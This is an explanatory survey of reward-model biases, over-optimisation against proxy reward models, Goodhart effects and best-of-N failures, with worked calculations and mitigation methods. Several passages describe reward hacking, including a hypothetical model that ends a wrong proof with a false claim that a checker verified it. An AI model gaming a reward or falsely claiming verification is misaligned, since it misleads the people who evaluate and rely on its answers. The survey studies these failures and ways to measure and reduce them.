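Reward models can learn to reward a feature because it often appears in the answers that people choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. If a reward model's only input were whether each answer contained a list, it would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs by scoring the answer with the list higher by ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64.

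Training on the data behind the Paris example produced a penalty for web links in the same way. The commenter counted 1,139 pairs in which only one answer contained a link, and raters had rejected that answer in 940 of them. The same calculation gives a penalty of 1.55. The raters may have had good reasons in most of these cases, but a network that learns the general rule will also penalise useful links.

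Bharadwaj and colleagues then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models they tested, which included LLM judges, favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time. A win rate on edited pairs shows the direction of an effect but gives little information about its size, because if two answers are otherwise identical, even a bonus of 0.01 makes the version with the list win every time. The increase from 65.5% to 89.5% therefore does not necessarily mean that the models exaggerate the value of lists.

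The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, so people seem to like lists too. For jargon and vague claims, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs each. Across all five features studied, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the edited pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

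Adding training pairs that label the version with the unwanted feature as worse can reduce this kind of mistake. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

A harder problem arises when raters cannot check the facts. Suppose each pair has one right and one wrong answer, one answer sounds more confident, and confidence is unrelated to correctness. Raters recognise the right answer in 60% of pairs and otherwise choose the more confident one. They will choose the right answer in 80% of pairs and the confident answer in 70%. A reward model must reward confidence to predict these choices well, however many pairs it trains on, so fixing the problem requires better labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague answers may benefit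 similarly, because raters find vague claims harder to disprove.

### Correlation with the score and effect on the score

A feature can be more common in high-scoring answers without causing their scores. Suppose a reward model penalizes only errors, and wrong answers tend to be longer. Short answers will score higher on average, but shortening a wrong answer without removing the error will not raise its score.

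Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a feature's effect as the average change in score from adding it while everything else about the answer stays the same:

effect = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

Nobody can produce such pairs perfectly, because a language model asked to change one feature of an answer often changes others too. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to reverse the feature and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites. Accidental changes should appear in both and cancel out, provided they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.

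To test this, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, so the vowel had no effect. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would have wrongly suggested that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

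On real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

Fein and colleagues avoided that mistake by editing answers, but they rewrote each solution only once. The language model that expanded the solutions may have added awkward phrases or errors, which could explain part of the newer reward models' lower accuracy. Their correction does not rule this out, because they derived its direction from the same kind of rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing such shortcuts, guards against accidental errors by rejecting any edit to a maths or code answer that drops any of the original numbers.

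A feature that affects the score can also correlate with correctness, and then it helps to identify right answers until someone deliberately changes it. Suppose that a hedge lowers an answer's score by one point, and that 10 of 50 right answers and 30 of 50 wrong ones contain a hedge. The hedges lower the average score of right answers by 0.2 and of wrong answers by 0.6, which adds 0.4 to the gap between them. If an instruction then removes every hedge, the mean score of all 100 answers rises by 0.4, but accuracy remains 50% and the gap shrinks by 0.4.

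Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Spurious features often correlate with one another, so penalising one can increase the reward a model gains from another. When they trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with a penalty on length, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

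Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment does not separate the effect of greater confidence from the effect of having less room to work out an answer. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering true quality.

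## Over-optimisation measured with a proxy and a gold reward model

A reward model that overrates confident answers may do little harm when it chooses between two ordinary answers. The harm can grow as a system searches harder for high scores, because the search finds more of the answers that the reward model overrates. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, since researchers would need new judgements at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters.

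### How the experiment works

The gold reward model stands in for the raters, and its score counts as the true quality of an answer within the experiment. It has 6 billion parameters and comes from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which are smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

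The researchers then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against one proxy at a time. In some runs, they sampled N answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In others, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to update the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. The gold model scored the resulting answers but was not used in the optimisation. Gold scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the average for the original language model.

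The amount of optimisation is the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a system keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen subset. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 10% of answers gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, and accepting only the top 1% gives 4.6.

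For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues used the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not always the exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is close to exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with most long answers.

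### The two curves and their peaks

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with one curve for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score initially improves, and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both vary with the method and the proxy.

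The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

Take a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 as illustrative coefficients for best-of-N. The peak is then at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2:

| d | KL divergence | Approximate N | Gold score |
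|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.0 |

Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 22,000 would take 150 times as much compute and produce worse answers. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.09, where d = exp(1) = 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4.

Gao and colleagues found these curves by trial and error. They chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

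*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and two similar methods, none of which uses a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements of summaries replaced the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the curve's logarithmic term.

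*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In training on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score later reached 72%, but by step 600 the gold score had fallen below its peak.

### Proxy size, data and the choice of method

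Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and *b* fell as the proxies grew. A small fall in *b* can move the peak a long way. For example, with *a* = 0.8, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 2.72 to *d* = 5.29 and raises the peak gold score from 1.09 to 1.59.

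More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which gives an average loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the language model that writes the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

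KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. It grows with the logarithm of N in best-of-N and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence to reach the same gold score. The two methods look more alike when gold scores are plotted against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold peak.

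Adding a KL penalty to training did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the predicted gold score rises by b·d·ln k. In the example above, covering the distance to the peak in two stages would raise the gold score from 1.09 to 1.84. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same after retraining and that distances add up across stages, which the experiment did not test.

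### Four ways a proxy can fail

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described them with simple models.

A regressional effect comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose a reward model's score for an essay is the essay's true quality plus independent noise. The top-scored essay out of 100 is probably good, but it probably also has favourable noise. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an essay with a given score is

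average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. With equal variances, an essay that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average in expectation. The score exaggerates the improvement, but essays with higher scores are still better on average. This simple kind of noise therefore cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls.

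An extremal effect occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if the training answers to science questions run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better, a reward model may learn to reward length and give its highest score to a rambling answer of 3,000 words. Gao and colleagues think that extremal effects are the main reason gold scores fall.

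A causal effect occurs when a change raises the score without changing what made high-scoring answers good. Careful answers to medical questions often cite studies, so a reward model may learn to reward citations. Telling a language model to add citations to every answer would raise scores without making the answers more careful. Garrabrant notes that causal effects disappear when one selects from existing cases instead of intervening. For example, selecting answers that already have citations would still tend to favour careful ones. By this definition, best-of-N avoids causal effects, while training or a new system prompt can produce them.

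An adversarial effect requires an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue its own goal. For example, a language model that has inferred how a reward model grades proofs might end a wrong proof with a false claim that an independent checker has confirmed it. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiment too weak to use such strategies and warned that their curves may not hold for more capable models.

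*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets b as mostly reflecting extremal effects, and attributes the gold score's slower initial rise, compared with the proxy score, to regressional effects. The experiment did not separate these causes. In the comments on a LessWrong post of the same name, a member of the research team agreed that the boundaries between them are blurry, except for some regressional effects.

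The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses reward errors with heavy tails, where very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With such errors, some policies can reach arbitrarily high rewards even under a KL penalty, while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors have light tails instead, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful.

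### Similar accuracy, different over-optimisation

If regressional noise were the only problem, a reward model's accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a rise in its score is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out this prediction and tested it. Here accuracy is pairwise, with the gold model's order taken as correct. With normally distributed quality and noise, the relationship simplifies to

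real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. At 67% accuracy, only a quarter is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths.

To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the proxy and compared the gain in gold score with the gain from optimising the gold score directly.

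More accurate proxies usually gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different results. Scores from the gold model trained on unaltered labels hardly fell as optimisation increased, while scores from a gold model trained with 15% of the labels reversed fell noticeably under nearly every proxy. Several combinations were far from the predicted curve, which suggests that regressional noise was not the only cause.

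How informative the accuracy test was also depended on which answers it compared. The most informative tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the language model further towards high-quality answers, so the proxy's errors among those answers matter more. A single accuracy figure for a mixed set of pairs can hide these errors.

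Reversed labels are an artificial source of error. In another best-of-N test, the researchers instead varied the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the results much less well in this test than it did for reward models built on different language models.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. They studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better, instead of giving each a numerical score. Some gave the verdict directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Both kinds learned from labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

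On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the direct judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained with the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings. The experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused this difference, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. One reasoning judge was more useful for training language models when its accuracy was 79.2% than later in its own training, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

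### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They argue that the largest achievable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. While K is below ln M, the gain can grow with √K. This matches the early part of the best-of-N curve, where the gold score is nearly proportional to d. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no more benefit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better answers.

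The proof assumes that the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. A system using this data can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M answers, or of the fraction that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, at about the square root of the logarithm of their number.

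Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, then applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak of each gold curve. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

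A formula based on ln M did almost as well for this proxy, at 99.0%, so its results do not settle the exact form. Statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no added noise. The formula also fitted well when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Either form implies strongly diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M only from 2.53 to 3.55.

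The formula gives developers a rough guide to how N should grow with the amount of data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, a limit of ln M on useful divergence means that N should grow no faster than M. The provably achievable gains depend on √M instead, so a more cautious developer would increase N only in proportion to √M. With 100 times as much data, N would grow by a factor of at most 100 under the first rule and 10 under the second.

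The new formula adds to the earlier curves but does not replace them. It predicts how high the peak can be, but it levels off when K exceeds ln M, whereas a measured gold score may fall. The experiment also covers less than the theory. Each increase in M added new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the results do not show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the proxies.

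### Why the gold score is not a measure of correctness

A gold reward model is also trained to predict preferences, so it can share mistakes with the proxies. If both overrate confident answers, making every answer more confident raises both scores and counts as an improvement. The gold score can also fall while accuracy stays the same, for instance if correct answers become terser and the gold model gives terse answers lower scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

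They illustrate best-of-N with a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers as N increased:

| N | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. Going from 10 samples to 30,000 therefore raised the gold score even though, by an answer key, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Scores for a single question are noisy, so the riddle does not show how often this happens.

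Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It gave high ratings to the stories from one training run even though 94% of them had the same opening line. When the researchers had another language model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The advantage of the direct judges may therefore partly reflect how this one gold model scores stories.

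About a third of the evaluation prompts in the study by Aouad and colleagues concerned coding, and a tenth concerned maths. Unlike creative writing, many of these answers could have been checked objectively, but the gold model scored them without running the programs or comparing the results with known solutions.

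## Choosing the highest-scored answer to problems that can be checked

On problems with known answers, a checker can replace the gold reward model. A small 2024 experiment did this with the MATH problems. The experimenter used a weak 1.6-billion-parameter language model to write many solutions to each problem, and trained a classifier to tell solutions that reached the right answer from those that did not. The classifier then chose the solution it scored highest out of N for problems outside its training set. As N grew, the share of right answers among its choices often rose and then fell.

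The classifier was trained on labels of whether each answer was correct, so a human preference for long or polite answers cannot explain the fall. Ordinary errors in a learned scorer are enough to cause it.

In a second test, the experimenter subtracted a small multiple of a stronger maths model's score from the classifier's score. When solutions had nearly equal classifier scores, this favoured the one that the stronger model rated lower. Accuracy fell a lot before the classifier's own score dropped much. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that two sets of solutions can have nearly the same score and very different accuracy.

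### How a rare wrong answer can win

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right and score 3, and 39% are wrong and score 1. The remaining 1% are wrong in an unusual way, perhaps ending with a false claim to have checked the result, and score 5. Wrong answers then average 1.1, and a right answer outscores a wrong one in 97.5% of pairs.

Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of the unusual wrong ones. This happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.39^N.

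| N | Chance of returning a right answer | Average top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 2.24 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 3.08 |
| 32 | 72.5% | 3.55 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 4.27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4.99 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 5, while the average top score keeps rising.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this mechanism in general. Best-of-N succeeds only if a right answer scores higher than every wrong one. For small N, this depends mostly on whether right or wrong answers usually score higher, but for large N it depends on the upper tails, meaning how often each group produces exceptionally high scores.

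If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, the highest of m scores in either group is roughly that group's mean plus √(2 ln m) standard deviations. As the number of sampled answers, N, grows, the highest-scored answer therefore eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. For large N, the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. In the opposite case, accuracy falls at first and later recovers.

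Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong ones. If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it is about 3,000. The formula is approximate and ignores the share of answers that are right.

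### Scores of 10,000 answers per problem

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used an existing dataset of maths, formal proof and programming problems. It has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with the model that answered it. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2.

Right answers had a higher average score than wrong answers in 89% of cases. In 71%, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers' scores varied more, a combination that should eventually reduce accuracy.

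The fall may come only at a very large N. On grade-school maths answers from Llama 3 8B, the reward model RAMO gave right answers an average score of −2.8 and wrong ones −4.0, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.2. With these values, the formula gives a crossover at roughly 20 samples. For Skywork-Llama-8B on the same answers, the averages were 11 and 5.7 and the standard deviations about 4.7 and 5.3, which gives a crossover at more than a billion samples. The calculation is only illustrative, because the formula applies to a single problem and these statistics summarise many.

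Average accuracy can also rise while best-of-N gets worse on some problems. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192 over all problems, but fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset with reward hacking. Some of this fall is expected because the subset was chosen for reward hacking. At N = 8,192, each sample also contains more than half of the available answers, so the result for a problem depends heavily on its few highest-scoring answers.

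Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling early that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 answers, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. Sampling stops if the lower group's scores vary more and the number of answers has passed the estimated N*. With a budget of 8,192 answers and Skywork-Qwen-8B, this reduced sampling by 28% and raised accuracy on the reward-hacking subset from 4.9% to 8.6%, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. The method can mislabel the two groups if wrong answers score higher on average. According to the theory, this could cause harmful stopping in only 1.4% of cases.

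### Verifiers that only pass or fail an answer

A verifier that outputs only pass or fail cannot give a rare wrong answer a higher score than every right one. Its accuracy levels off instead of collapsing. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N with such a verifier approaches the verifier's precision, the share of passed answers that are right:

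precision = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

Here p is the share of all answers that are right, α is the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, and β is the chance that it fails a right one. With p = 30%, α = 10% and β = 20%, accuracy approaches 77%. Halving α raises the limit to 87%, while reducing β to zero raises it only to 81%.

The limit is much lower on hard problems. If only 1% of answers are right, the same verifier has a precision of 7.5%, meaning that only 7.5% of the answers it passes are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a passing answer is more likely to be wrong if the model needed many attempts to get one past the verifier. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found that the error rate rose with the number of attempts needed. LLM judges underestimated these errors.

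### How many samples an imperfect scorer needs

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, estimate the cost of an imperfect scorer in extra samples. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. Then

quality = r × score + independent noise

Choosing the highest score does not select for the noise, so the chosen answer's expected quality is r times the expected highest score. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln N) and approaches this value for large N. An imperfect scorer with N′ samples therefore matches a perfect scorer with N samples when

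r√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N), or N′ = N^(1/r²)

With N = 10 and r = 0.5, the exponent is 4, so the imperfect scorer needs 10,000 samples.

This formula greatly overstates the number of samples needed when N is small. The expected highest of 10 normal scores is 1.54, but √(2 ln 10) is 2.15. With r = 0.5, the imperfect scorer needs an expected highest score of 2 × 1.54, or 3.08, which takes only about 570 samples. In Reddy and Karmakar's simulations with r = 0.5 and N from 4 to 16, the formula's estimate was 8 to 24 times too high.

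If the normal assumption fails, the formula can also greatly overestimate the reward model's performance. In the earlier example with rare wrong answers, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.92, and the formula predicts that the reward model would need about 5 samples to do as well as a perfect scorer with 4. A perfect scorer with 4 samples returns a right answer 97.4% of the time, but the reward model never exceeds 94.2%, however many samples it chooses from.

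Reddy and Karmakar found that a scorer's correlation can overstate or understate how well it chooses answers. They divided the quality of the answers a scorer chose by the quality of a perfect scorer's choices. This ratio is 100% at N = 1, where there is only one answer to choose from. In a synthetic programming task, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% at N = 4,096. An LLM judge choosing among real programs achieved 74% at N = 32, even though its correlation was only about 0.12.

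Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that gives coarse grades can have a low ordinary correlation and still choose well. When Reddy and Karmakar used a rank correlation instead and simulated the choices, their predictions for LLM judges had a median error of about 4%.

In the experiments with real programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 solutions to each problem. Two LLM judges graded the code without running it, and unit tests determined its true quality. With Haiku as the judge, the ratio on a set of short Python tasks fell from 83.5% at N = 2 to 72.9% at N = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The ratio can fall even when the chosen programs do not get worse, because a perfect scorer's choices improve as N grows.

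The programs also included rare wrong answers that were rated highly, although nobody had asked the model to write deceptive code. On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, Haiku gave a grade of at least 0.8 to a program whose test result was 0.2 or lower.

### Accuracy with 32, 64 and 128 answers

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared many scorers on the same solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and each scorer chose one from 32, 64 or all 128 of them. The paper's other results imply that a single solution was right about 47% of the time on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and about 81% of the time on GSM8K.

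The table shows the percentage of right answers. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution.

| Scorer | MATH500: 32 | 64 | 128 | GSM8K: 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (reward model) | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
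| EurusPRM-Stage1 (process reward model) | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (LLM judge) | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

On MATH500, choosing the answer that the Skywork and INF-ORM models scored highest raised accuracy seven or eight points above that of a single answer, but quadrupling the number of answers added almost nothing. This fits the small gains that Viola often found from best-of-32 on PPE. Changes of a point or two on 500 problems may be due to chance.

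The answers that EurusPRM-Stage1 scored highest were correct less often than a single answer on both benchmarks, and their accuracy fell steadily as N grew. GRM-Gemma-2B showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues' agentic verifier gained the most from extra answers on MATH500. It checks a solution from the problem to the answer and from the answer to the problem, and can run Python code while doing so. Its score is the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether the solution is correct. They trained it from Qwen3-4B, rewarding verdicts that matched the known result.

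Even without this training, Qwen3-4B was a better scorer on MATH500 than a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Much of the agentic verifier's advantage therefore seems to come from reasoning about the solution before scoring it. The verifier's full check uses about 8,300 tokens per solution, compared with 2,600 for the base model.

### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak scorers can do much better together if they make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 reward models and LLM judges in a method called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering maths, science and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

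| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have raised accuracy by 23.5 points over taking the first answer. Weaver achieved 82% of that improvement, and the top-ranked reward model achieved 18%. Averaging the scores of ten reward models helped very little, because poor models counted as much as good ones.

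Weaver first turns each score into a vote for "right" or "wrong" and discards uninformative verifiers. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. For example, suppose that half of all answers are right and that three verifiers, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, make independent errors. The first verifier agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. If two verifiers have accuracies a and b, their agreement rate A satisfies

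2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three agreement rates therefore determine the three accuracies, provided that the verifiers are better than chance.

Weaver uses the estimated accuracies to weight the votes. If the 90% verifier votes "right" and the two 60% verifiers vote "wrong", the odds that the answer is right are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3), or 4 to 1. A simple majority vote would reject this answer, although it has an 80% chance of being right.

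The calculation relies on the reward models making independent errors. If several of them overrate confident answers, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the benefit of adding verifiers shrank as their number grew, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very difficult maths problems where few of the sampled answers were right.

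Weaver needs correctness labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are right. Running all the verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to reproduce Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

### Tuning how strongly the score decides

Another way to limit the damage from an unreliable score is to give it less influence over the choice. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a method called soft best-of-N, which chooses answer i with probability

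P(i) = e^(λ × score of i) / (sum of e^(λ × score) over all N answers)

With λ = 0, every answer is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose a sample of 100 answers from the earlier example contains 60 right answers that score 3, 39 wrong ones that score 1 and one wrong answer that scores 5. Ordinary best-of-N always returns the wrong answer that scores 5. Soft best-of-N returns a right answer 60% of the time with λ = 0, 83% with λ = 1, 52% with λ = 2 and 2% with λ = 4. A moderate λ works because the 60 right answers together outweigh the one extreme score. Soft best-of-N is not always the best option, since drawing only five answers and returning the highest-scored one would give a right answer 94% of the time.

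Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding a good value of λ or N. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then finds the setting at which a further increase would no longer raise the expected true reward. For ordinary best-of-N, the percentile u of the chosen answer has density N·u^(N−1), so one set of labelled answers is enough to estimate the expected true reward for many values of N.

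The search relies on a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. This is reasonable if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases. A more irregular relationship between score and quality can produce several turning points, for instance if a few right answers score even higher than the overrated wrong ones.

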